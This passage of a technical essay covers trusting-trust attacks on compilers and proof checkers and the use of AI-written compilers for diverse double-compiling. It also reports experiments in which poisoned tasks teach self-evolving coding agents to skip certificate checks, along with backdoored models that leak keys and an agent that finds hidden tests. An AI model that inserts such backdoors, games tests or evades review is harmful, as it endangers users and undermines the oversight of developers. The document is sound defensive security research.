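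Solidus is in the same position as CompCert, since its theorem is about a Lean program that another compiler has to turn into a binary. The same is true of lean-zip, a compression library that, according to *who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and proved correct. AI greatly reduced the work of producing both proofs, but neither covers the binary, and Goerigk's objection applies to both.

zkSecurity describes a way to avoid this by having AI write proofs about machine code directly. In one example, the specification states that a piece of code adds two 256-bit numbers and moves the stack pointer by 32. Twenty lines of Lean then prove it. No compiler comes between the theorem and the code, although somebody still has to run Lean.

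### What people still have to trust

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides what must still be trusted after a proof into formal models (such as a description of the processor), parts of the system that have no model, and the tools that check the proof. All the results below also depend on the real hardware behaving like its model.

| Result | Models and specifications | Parts outside the proof | Proof tools |
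|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | C and assembly language | extractor, handwritten OCaml, OCaml compiler, assembler, linker | Rocq |
| CakeML | the CakeML language and the processor | some C code for input and output, operating system | HOL4 |
| seL4 binary check | C, the ARM processor and the kernel's specification | assembly routines | HOL4, Isabelle (another proof assistant), automatic solvers |
| xv6 | a whole RISC-V computer and the theorem's wording | none of the build tools | Rocq |
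| Claude's library proofs | the RISC-V processor, Linux and the no-crash property | none of the build tools | Rocq |

A mistake in a model can be as serious as one in a compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model while using it.

### Attacking the proof checker

Proof assistants must themselves be compiled. A tampered compiler could recognise the source of a proof checker and make the resulting binary accept any proof that contained a secret marker. The attacker could then use a false proof to certify a Trojan compiler as correct. If the tampered compiler also copied the backdoor into its own later versions, rebuilding the checker from clean source wouldn't remove it. There is no public record of such an attack, but nothing about proof checkers prevents one.

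An attacker may be able to get Rocq to accept a false proof without tampering with anything. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that Rocq has had about one critical bug a year. One let users prove a false statement using a data type with more than 255 cases. Rocq also has options that switch off some safety checks, and with one of those checks off, a few lines are enough to prove a contradiction. A separate program, `coqchk`, rechecks finished proofs and can list any disabled checks.

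Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert's developers are very unlikely to have exploited such a bug by accident. That is reasonable for honest authors, but less reassuring when the author is an attacker or an AI agent that searches for anything the checker will accept. Rocq's record suggests that *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) is too optimistic, at least about large proof assistants, in calling it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. Kleppmann's reason is that the checker is small and itself verified.

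Smaller checkers leave less room for bugs and are easier for people to read. Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero aims to be a minimal proof checker that can verify its own binary, so that the proof covers the machine code that does the checking. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes a specification for x86 binaries, along with enough about Linux for them to read input and write output, in a logic no stronger than basic arithmetic.

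A checker can't be used alone to prove itself correct, however, because a tampered version could accept a false proof of its own correctness, just as B reproduces itself from clean source. The proof is convincing only if people also check it with a different checker. This is easier than DDC because anyone can recheck a proof file, and the two checkers only have to agree on whether the proof is valid, not produce identical bytes. Somebody could even write a new checker years after the proof appeared, when the attacker could no longer plan for it.

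*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) reports that Metamath Zero can check the main Metamath library, a large collection of mathematical proofs, in under 200 milliseconds. It also presents another checker for the same format, written in the language Zig. In a presentation (Lean, 2026), Lean's developers list a reference checker in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. They invite others to submit their own, since disagreements between checkers can reveal bugs that no single checker would find.

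Checkers from different authors may still share a compiler. A backdoor in the Rust compiler could affect both of the Rust checkers, though not necessarily the one in C++. Different checkers may also share a mistaken specification or processor model, in which case they will all accept the same misleading theorem. The full-source bootstrap may solve the shared-compiler problem. Somebody could write a checker in C simple enough for one of the bootstrap's early compilers, then build it from hex0 without relying on any large compiler binary.

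## Compilers and build tools written or changed by AI

To use DDC on a language with only one compiler, someone must first write a second one. Courant and colleagues spent about two person-months doing this for OCaml. In January 2026, *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of research on language models and compilers, reported that there were still few good studies of models writing core compiler parts. A month later, Anthropic published a C compiler that a team of AI agents had written in two weeks.

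### Claude's C Compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel to write a C compiler in Rust. To find the limits of what the model could do, he asked for a compiler that could build the Linux kernel. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The copies had no internet access. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests they used to check their progress.

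The result, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), has about 100,000 lines of code and needs only Rust's standard library. It can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the project relied on GCC both during development and in the finished compiler.

GCC was the reference compiler during development. The agents made quick progress while each could take a different failing test, but the kernel is one huge program, and all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini therefore wrote a script that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with CCC and the rest with GCC. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in one of the files CCC had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

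The finished compiler still calls GCC for one part of the x86 kernel. A PC traditionally starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. CCC's version exceeded 60 kilobytes. The agents had also left the assembler and linker until last, and both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration video.

### How other people tested it

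*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison published three days after Carlini's article, had less success with the kernel. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, while GCC handled the files in assembly language. But the linker reported about 40,000 errors because CCC had written faulty entries for two of the kernel's tables. The database program SQLite answered every query correctly when compiled with CCC, but it took over two hours to finish a benchmark that took 10 seconds with the version GCC compiled without optimisation.

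John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which test compilers with random C programs, mainly to find miscompilations. In a miscompilation, the compiler reports no error but the binary does something the C standard doesn't allow. An early report on CCC's GitHub page listed 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs.

Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen on CCC in a loop. Whenever it found a miscompilation, he used another tool to shrink the test program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more miscompilations. A similar run with Csmith found none either.

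Nearly all of the 11 bugs concerned the size or sign of integers. Regehr thought they were mistakes someone would make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely, and he couldn't recall finding a similar bug in GCC. He expects CCC to have more bugs in parts of C that the two tools don't cover. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found that CCC also accepts many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. This hardly matters for DDC, since the source of a working compiler is normally valid.

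### Later AI-written compilers

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes jcc, a later C compiler also written in Rust. Agents using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its 219,676 lines in about five days. Using the model cost $44.38, less than a four-hundredth of the price of CCC, though the two projects had different goals.

The specification for jcc banned the agents from translating or linking any source code from Clang. Huang and colleagues tested the compiler three times on the same 100 Csmith programs. At first, 61 passed, 29 failed to compile, 6 were miscompiled and 4 timed out. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other 7 also timed out with Clang. These results are encouraging, but 100 programs are too few to show that jcc is as reliable as Regehr's repaired version of CCC.

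Another model, GLM 5.2, wrote a separate version of jcc. After DeepSeek's model took over that version, the compiler eventually passed all 1,820 programs in one of its test collections. The collection originally had 1,870 programs, but the agents removed some for documented reasons, such as features the compiler didn't support, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the compiler works correctly.

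### Whether an AI-written compiler can check another compiler

In DDC, the second compiler, T, has to translate the source of A's parent accurately, and it mustn't contain a backdoor that affects the test. Wheeler already suggested writing a private T. At jcc's price, a tester could order a new compiler after the suspect binary is published, use it once and throw it away. An attacker who tampered with A beforehand couldn't have studied T, because T didn't exist yet.

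Bugs in T are less of a problem than they might seem, because an ordinary bug won't reproduce A's backdoor by accident. It is far more likely to crash stage 1 or change some instructions in stage 2, and the tester would notice either problem.

However, a bug in T can hide a similar bug in A. Wheeler's trial on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) exposed a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers only because GCC compiled the same code correctly. CCC's early bugs were similar, so a match with the unrepaired CCC would be stronger evidence against a backdoor in A than against accidental bugs.

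Most of GCC's influence on CCC is harmless. The agents used GCC to find out which files CCC had compiled wrongly, which gave a backdoor in GCC's binary no obvious way into CCC's source. They may have picked up GCC's behavior where the C standard is vague, which helps if the compiler under test was written with GCC in mind. The assembler and linker matter more, because if the tester uses GCC's usual ones with CCC, they are part of T and the tester has to trust them too.

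CCC and jcc are both written in Rust, so their binaries come from the Rust compiler, rustc, which was itself built through a long series of earlier binaries. A tampered rustc could add a backdoor to CCC or jcc, but a backdoor that caused a false match is as far-fetched as the similar attack on Camlboot, since T would again be brand new. A cautious tester could still build rustc through mrustc, or have the model write a compiler in simple C that one of the early compilers in the hex0 chain can build.

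The model learned from existing compilers. Regehr notes that the training data for Codex includes many of them, and that models are good at carrying ideas from one programming language to another. Shape of Code searched for some of CCC's comments elsewhere and found no matches, but this rules out only the crudest copying. Knight and Leveson found that even independent human programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and a model trained on GCC and Clang is less independent than they were. This makes shared bugs more likely, but not shared backdoors. A trusting-trust backdoor is absent from the published source, so a model can't learn it from there.

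Somebody might instead have trained the model to plant a backdoor of its own. The backdoor would have to be in T's source code, where a reader could find it, but few people will read 100,000 lines of machine-written code. Regehr accepted Codex's fixes because they worked, and wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." If the tester asks for a general C compiler and doesn't tell the model which binary the compiler will be used to check, such a backdoor is much harder to target at that binary.

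An AI-written compiler can be a good trusted compiler (T) for finding backdoors with diverse double-compiling if the tester controls how it is built. It needs heavy testing first, or its own bugs will cause most of the mismatches.

### A check of tcc, as an illustration

Nobody seems to have published a DDC test with an AI-written compiler. The plan below is only an illustration of how somebody might use CCC to check tcc. Let A be a tcc binary that was built with itself, and S its source:

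```
first check that A(S) = A
stage 1 = CCC(S)
stage 2 = (stage 1)(S)
compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit
```

The tester would first build CCC, with Regehr's fixes, on a computer that had never run A. CCC would then compile tcc's source to produce stage 1.

The bytes of stage 1 would be very different from those of A. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gives a small example of such a difference in a function that adds two whole numbers. CCC copies each number to memory as 8 bytes where GCC copies 4, though the programs give the same answer. Stage 1 would also be slow, perhaps very slow, but it has to do only one job. The tester could run tcc's own tests on it before going on.

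Stage 1 would then compile S again. Tcc has its own assembler and linker, so the ones that CCC used would no longer matter. Both A and stage 2 would contain some start-up code from the system's C library, which this test wouldn't check.

Wheeler found two bugs in the version of tcc he used, and they would probably make the files differ even if nobody had planted a backdoor. The tester would have to fix those bugs first. If the files still differed, the tester could repeat the test with jcc. If CCC and jcc led to different results, one of them probably had a bug, and the tester could track it down as Regehr did.

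A match would add to Wheeler's result, because his second compiler, GCC, was also an ancestor of the tcc he tested. But GNU Mes, which compiles tcc in the full-source bootstrap, is already a better choice for tcc because it is far smaller than CCC and comes from a seed that people can read. AI-written compilers would be more useful for a language like Haskell, where nobody had managed to build the main compiler without an earlier copy of it.

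### When one model wrote both compilers

If the same model wrote both A and T, it would probably misinterpret some of the same obscure parts of the language both times, so a match would be weaker evidence that A has no accidental faults.

If the model wrote clean source for A but tampered with its binary, diverse double-compiling would miss the tampering only if T led to exactly the same tampered bytes. Two separate sessions wouldn't produce those bytes by chance, or just because they share a tendency to insert backdoors. They could if both had access to the same hidden file, or if somebody had trained the model to insert one particular payload.

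In the system that Huang and colleagues built, an agent's private memory disappears when its session ends, but the next agent inherits the code, tests and notes. The project needs these to continue, but one session could also use them to leave a payload for another. Agents that write T therefore shouldn't see anything from A's project. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence. The two later versions of GLM's jcc, one by GLM and one by DeepSeek's model, both began as the same 105,420 lines of code.

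This problem will soon arise in practice with Jasper, a language that Luis Lavena is building with AI agents. Its compiler is written in an existing language, Crystal. In *Jasper rough cut*, Lavena (2026) plans to rewrite the compiler in Jasper, after which building it will require an earlier copy. The Crystal version, if kept, could serve as T. The test could then show whether somebody had tampered with the new compiler's binary after the switch, but it would be a weak check on the agents because they worked on both versions.

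A tester who distrusts the model can choose a T that the model had no part in making. A compiler that predates language models is a good candidate, as are the early compilers in the hex0 chain. Diverse double-compiling with either will not reveal a backdoor that the model put in A's source.

A model can also do the compiling itself. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a language model could replace the part of a compiler that optimises programs for graphics processors. In principle such a model could serve as T, because T's output may vary as long as it is always accurate. DDC couldn't test the model as A, though, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and there is no source code that a second compiler could turn into the same numbers. It would make more sense to check each translation separately, as the seL4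 researchers did with GCC's output.

### What each check can catch

An AI system can affect a toolchain in very different ways, depending on what it is allowed to change. It might only propose changes to the compiler's source, or it might be able to overwrite the installed tools, or it might run the build that produces the official release. The usual checks don't work equally well against all of these:

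| What a malicious AI does | Source review | Independent rebuild | DDC | Full-source bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proposes a backdoor in the compiler's source | can catch it | misses it | misses it | builds it in |
| alters an installed tool | misses it | catches it if the other builders have clean tools | catches an altered compiler, and other tools if the tester replaces them too | replaces the tool with a clean one |
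| alters the result of the release build | misses it | catches it | catches it if the release is the compiler under test | gives a clean build to compare with the release |

### Proposed changes to the source

If an AI can only propose changes, any backdoor it adds will be in the source code, and catching it depends on the people who review the changes. The other checks would miss it because they only establish that a binary matches its source. They are still worth running because they ensure that users get the code that people reviewed.

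A compiler can pass its tests and still contain a backdoor. If only one particular program triggers the backdoor, random testing won't reveal it, however many programs the tester tries. Reviewers also have to check every version of the source code, or they could miss a "pop-up" attack, in which the backdoor is in the source only briefly.

Agents that repair compilers will add to this work. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) presents tools and a benchmark for agents that fix bugs in LLVM, the project that Clang belongs to. It reports that models had more trouble with compilers than with ordinary software. In Regehr's tests, Codex went badly wrong once, when he accidentally gave it an invalid program. He noticed the obvious mistake and threw the change away, but a deliberately harmful change would look like an ordinary bug fix.

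### What compiler projects allow

Several projects adopted rules for AI-written contributions in 2026, and GCC's are among the strictest. Its steering committee approved a working group on the subject in April, when, according to GCC, developers had begun to submit code written wholly or partly with language models. The committee announced its decision on 29 July. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from AI-generated material. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) explains that the limit is roughly 15 lines, the point at which copyright begins to matter.

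GCC also requires a human to submit each change, understand it and answer questions about it. A human must decide whether to accept the change, and a model may not commit code to the repository. Contributors can still use AI to find bugs or help with reviews. The project will revisit the policy by the start of 2027.

GCC makes an exception for test cases, which may be AI-generated at any length. This is sensible for ordinary tests, but the xz attacker hid a backdoor among test files. Reviewers can limit the risk by requiring tests that people can read and making sure the build never uses the tests.

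LLVM was more permissive. It adopted its rule after a rise during 2025 in what LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions". Contributors can use any tools they like, but the wording under review in January 2026, in Kleckner (2026), *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, requires them to read everything the model wrote before asking anyone else to review it.

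Five Rust teams adopted a policy on language models for the repository that contains the compiler. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, stresses that the policy isn't an official position on language models and doesn't apply to the whole Rust project. According to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, contributors must arrange AI-written code with a reviewer beforehand, test it fully and label it. Both the contributor and the reviewer must understand the code, and it should be unlikely to break Rust's safety guarantees.

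Guix considered a much broader rule in May 2026, when Courtès proposed in *Standing up for human crafting* that the project not use generative AI, though it could accept up to 15 lines of AI-written code from a contributor. Guix would also have refused to package software written mostly by AI, and the draft named Claude's C Compiler as an example. Guix lists the proposal as withdrawn. Under a draft of the project's procedure, that happens if even one team member disapproves or fewer than a quarter reply, so the withdrawal doesn't show that most members opposed it.

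These rules mostly deal with copyright and reviewers' time, not backdoors. They also rely on contributors' honesty. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that a maintainer can't tell from a change whether a person or a model wrote it. LLVM's and Rust's rules still help against a backdoor because they require somebody to understand the code before it is merged. A ban helps less because an attacker will ignore it.

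### Write access to the installed tools

An AI that can overwrite the compiler, the linker or the `strip` utility doesn't have to get malicious code past a reviewer. It could carry out the attack that Thompson described, or the one that Malka and colleagues built, and leave all the source code clean.

An AI agent that works on the compiler every day would also have an advantage over Thompson, whose triggers were easy to break. It would see changes to the relevant lines coming, or make them itself, and could update the trigger in time. Human attackers risk discovery each time they return to update a trigger, but the agent's regular work gives it a reason to be on the machine.

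DDC is the right check for a compiler that such an agent could have altered, as long as the agent can't alter T or the computer that runs the test. The tester should replace the assembler, linker and strip as well. An independent rebuild will also reveal the alteration, unless the developers have already distributed the altered tool as part of the official toolchain. A full-source bootstrap provides clean tools even then, provided the agent can't change the programs that run it.

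Prevention is easier, because developers can make sure that changes to the toolchain don't last. Telling AI agents to leave it alone isn't enough, since they sometimes work around restrictions. Carlini ran his agents with the usual permission checks turned off, and one of them accidentally shut itself down by killing every copy of the command shell. But each session started in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the working environment, and agents passed on their work only through the shared code repository. If an agent had altered a tool in its container, the change would have been lost when the session ended.

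Developers who can't work this way can at least record the hashes of their tools in a place the agent can't modify, and check the tools against them before each release. This detects changes made after the hashes were first recorded, but not earlier ones.

### Release builds

An AI that runs the release build could briefly swap a source file, as SUNSPOT did at SolarWinds. The published source and the compiler would both be clean afterwards. DDC would catch this only if the release was itself a compiler and the tester checked the exact file that was released. A clean result for the compiler doesn't show that other programs the AI built with it are clean.

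An independent rebuild is the natural check on an AI agent that writes or changes compilers and build tools, if the build is reproducible and the other builders don't depend on the same agent. Debian's rule on reproducible packages therefore helps against a malicious agent as well as a human intruder.

The agent must not control the rebuild instructions either. If it can choose the official build environment, it can pick one that contains an altered compiler, and everyone who follows the instructions will reproduce the backdoor. If it prepares the source archive, it can add something that isn't in the public repository, as the xz attacker did. People should choose the build environment before the build starts, and at least one of the other builders should build directly from the repository.

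In the project that produced jcc, people wrote the specification, supplied outside tests and set limits, but AI agents wrote the code, and other agents decided which changes to accept. If such a system also published the releases, people would need to review its source, rebuild its releases and test its compiler with tools it had never been able to change. They would also have to compare the files on a separate computer, because an agent that can edit the comparison program can make any two files appear to match.

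## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code and prompts that tell the model what to do and let it use tools. The scaffold is ordinary text, so an agent that can write software can write the next version of its own scaffold, and that version can write the one after. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) put such an agent in place of Thompson's compiler and tried to make it pass on a security hole.

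### How an agent improves itself

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps its changes and works better because of them. Some agents may update the model's parameters, but the three systems that Roesner and Kohno studied change only the scaffold.

The first is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and used test scores instead. The DGM keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

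1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. It reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the tasks and gets a score. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent had just two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a standard programming test, up from 20 per cent. One improvement let it replace a piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. The run took about two weeks.

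The second system, SICA, comes from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). The same agent solves the tasks and edits the scaffold, and a committee of language models reviews each change. The third, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), is a successor to the DGM. It puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes improvements into one editable program, so it can also change how it improves itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of many similar systems, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

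### An attacker who supplies only the tasks

Thompson had to install a tampered binary, but Roesner and Kohno's attacker controls only the tasks and how they are scored. The agent and the model are both clean at the start, and the attacker can't change either. An attacker could gain control of the tasks and scoring by publishing a set of tasks that developers later adopt, or by distributing an altered copy of a well-known set.

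The main experiment involved HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections to websites. A program that connects over HTTPS normally checks the site's certificate to confirm it has reached the right site. A program that skips the check still works, but someone who controls the network can impersonate the site and read or change the data. Roesner and Kohno wrote five "poisoned" tasks that an agent could pass only by skipping the check, and five clean ones that it could pass with the check on.

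After a few generations, they gave the evolved agents ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks involved ordinary websites and gave no reason to skip the check. The table gives the number of insecure solutions in each run:

| System | Model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
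| DGM, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

In the successful DGM runs, the agent had written a tool that produced code with the check turned off. SICA and Hyperagents had added instructions to their own prompts. Some of these instructions sounded conditional, such as advice to allow skipping the check "when needed", but the model followed them every time.

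The insecure habit also carried over to tasks mainly about something else, such as finding a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of every 15 attempts at these tasks, while the original agents never skipped it.

All three are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno knew of nobody using them to write software for real users.

### Why the attack worked in some runs and failed in others

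The attack depends on the agent overgeneralising. The agent could pass the poisoned tasks only by skipping the check, so it wrote itself a rule to skip it, which raised its score, and then applied the rule everywhere. The agent's later tasks did not penalise the rule, because a program that skips the check runs normally.

The published DGM was hard to attack because its prompt calls for general improvements and discourages fixes for particular tasks. In early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage tools that write reusable code, although an attacker in their threat model can't change the prompt. The DGM results show what a less carefully written prompt would permit, not a successful attack on the DGM as published.

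SICA and Hyperagents needed no such help. For Hyperagents, however, Roesner and Kohno had to fix a leak that let Claude Sonnet 4.5 find the hidden tests and reference answers in the task files' version history.

Even with the altered DGM prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an insecure tool in only one of two runs and never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools in DGM that kept the check on by default, but it skipped the check every time in SICA and Hyperagents. A model that resists the attack in one scaffold may therefore not resist it in another.

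The attack was much less successful with a backdoor like Thompson's, which made a program that should have returned one record return all of them if the request contained a certain keyword. SICA and Hyperagents never turned this into a general rule. In the DGM, one of several runs produced an agent that added the backdoor to new programs in 12 of 30 attempts. The agents mostly treated the keyword as a peculiarity of the tasks, whereas programmers often turn off certificate checks.

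Two other common bad habits spread at least partly in all three systems. The contaminated agents accepted signed data without checking the signature in 15 to 43 of 48 attempts. They also read configuration files in an unsafe way, though SICA and Hyperagents adopted a less dangerous form of this habit.

### Whether the contamination lasts

To find out whether an agent would recover, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further on other tasks. They then counted insecure solutions as before:

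| Further evolution on | DGM, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same poisoned tasks | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| the clean tasks | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| a general security benchmark | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| tasks designed to remove this fault | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The clean tasks had no effect because insecure code passes them too. The security benchmark's failure is more surprising, since Roesner and Kohno had added a task that tested certificate checks. But that task didn't mention HTTPS, so the agent solved it safely about half the time without using its insecure rule. There was little pressure to remove the rule, and it still applied whenever a task did mention HTTPS.

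The targeted tasks worked much better, but writing them required knowing what the poison was. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA made its instruction conditional, and the DGM wrote a second, safe tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes used it. These are single runs, so the exact numbers could easily change, but the pattern was the same in all three systems.

### Language models as reviewers

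SICA's committee has three reviewers, each with different instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making the insecure rule "universal and unconditional". Their objections were about complexity and testing.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed making it conditional again. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed in the final agent.

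Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, it approved the rule, partly because the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the new solutions were insecure. In the second, it objected, and all the new solutions were safe. This is one short experiment, but it suggests that a security reviewer can help and that test scores can influence its decisions. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the scaffold enforces regardless of the score.

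The rule would have been easier for a person or an ordinary code scanner to spot, because it was written in plain English or short pieces of Python, and scanners routinely look for disabled certificate checks.

### Comparison with Thompson's compiler

| | Thompson's compiler | The contaminated agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has to do | install a tampered binary once | get developers to use poisoned tasks |
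| What passes to the next version | code for the backdoor and for copying it | an instruction or a tool |
| How it passes on | the compiler inserts it into clean source | the new version starts as a copy of the old one |
| Whether copying is certain | yes, as long as the trigger matches | no, since the agent may change or delete it |
| Whether the product always has the flaw | yes, if the trigger matches | no, since the model may ignore the instruction |
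| Whether readers can see it | not in the source | yes, in the scaffold |

The bad instruction stays in a contaminated agent's scaffold only because nothing removes it. If somebody deleted it, the agent would probably stay clean unless it was given the poisoned tasks again. Roesner and Kohno didn't test this, but the original agents, which used the same models without the instruction, wrote safe code.

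An agent that restored the instruction after somebody deleted it would imitate Thompson's attack more closely. This seems possible in a system like Hyperagents, which can edit its own improvement step, but the experiments didn't include it. The restoring instruction would also have to be in the scaffold, where people could read it.

In compiler terms, these agents have a backdoor in their source. Thompson's warning about source-level checking doesn't apply to the scaffold, because it runs from the same text that people read. But people still have to read it, and after many generations a scaffold could become too long and complicated to review. The DGM's archive helps because it records each agent's parent and what changed, so a reviewer can go through the changes one at a time.

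### What would correspond to diverse double-compiling

A tester could evolve the agent again from its first version, changing the tasks, the model or both:

```
agent under test = evolve(first version, model 1, tasks 1)
comparison agent = evolve(first version, model 2, tasks 2)
compare how the two behave on the same new tasks
```

Two runs won't produce matching files, even with the same model and tasks, because models generate text partly at random and each change affects the next. In the two successful DGM runs, for example, the agents wrote different tools with different names. The tester therefore has to compare the agents' behaviour.

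Nobody seems to have tried this as a way to detect an unknown attack, but the experiments come close. With Qwen3.5-397B and SICA, changing only the tasks reduced the number of insecure solutions from 30 to zero. Changing only the model is less reliable. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have exposed the problem in the altered DGM but not in SICA, where both models learned the same bad rule. It is therefore more important to take the second set of tasks from an independent source than to use a different model, because this attacker works through the tasks.

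Comparing behaviour is a much weaker test than comparing bytes. If two compiler binaries are identical, they will behave the same way on every input, but a comparison of agents covers only the tasks that the tester thought of. Roesner and Kohno knew to look at certificate checks, but a tester who gave the agents only arithmetic problems would have found nothing. Two agents without backdoors will also differ in many harmless ways, so the tester would need a code scanner or a reviewer to pick out the differences that matter. The test is also slow, because a run of the DGM takes two weeks.

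A tester who controls the model may be able to replay the evolution exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models gave bit-for-bit identical output when the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. The tester would also need the original random numbers and the same results from every tool. Such a replay would correspond to Wheeler's regeneration check. It could confirm the developers' account of how they made the agent, but it would also reproduce the effect of any poisoned tasks.

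A small, readable seed wouldn't have stopped the attack. The DGM's first agent is simple enough to read, and the first version was clean in all three systems, but the attack came in later through poisoned tasks. Anyone who wants the assurance of a full-source bootstrap would have to read the tasks as source code, along with every change to the scaffold, and would still have to trust the model.

### Model weights as a seed that nobody can read

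A language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. All three systems use an already trained model in every generation and never rebuild it, so the model is part of the seed.

A coding agent's model is an enormous seed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an openly available model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, about 3,000 times as much as Guix's old seed.

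A model's weights are hard to audit both because there are so many of them and because no manual explains what a single weight does. A reader of hex0, by contrast, can look up each instruction in the processor's manual. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, and that people can only check whether the stated inputs produce it.

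The model is therefore a closer match for Thompson's binary than the scaffold is. If somebody tampered with the model, the agent could write backdoors even with a clean scaffold. Evolving the agent again from its first version wouldn't help if the tester used the same model.

Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, cites an experiment showing that models can be backdoored in practice. The security group ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then in one with 7 billion, and connected the larger model to the coding agent Codex. The model responded normally unless a chosen trigger appeared, in which case it sent out the project's passwords or keys. Both models are much smaller than DeepSeek's, and the experiment didn't involve an agent that rewrites itself.

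Swapping the model is at least practical. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first version of the agent solved 19 per cent. A tester could also run a finished scaffold with another company's model and compare the programs written with each model. However, a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase would show up only if the tester used that phrase.

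A backdoor in a model that stays the same doesn't have to copy itself, unlike a backdoor in a compiler. This would change if agents began to train their own successors, a step that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. None of these experiments tests whether a tampered model could pass a backdoor to a model it helped to train.

### How far training can be repeated

If people could repeat a model's training and get the same weights, they could check that the published model came from the stated data and code. The main obstacle is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

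Training involves huge numbers of such sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into parts and combine them in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the timing. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models.

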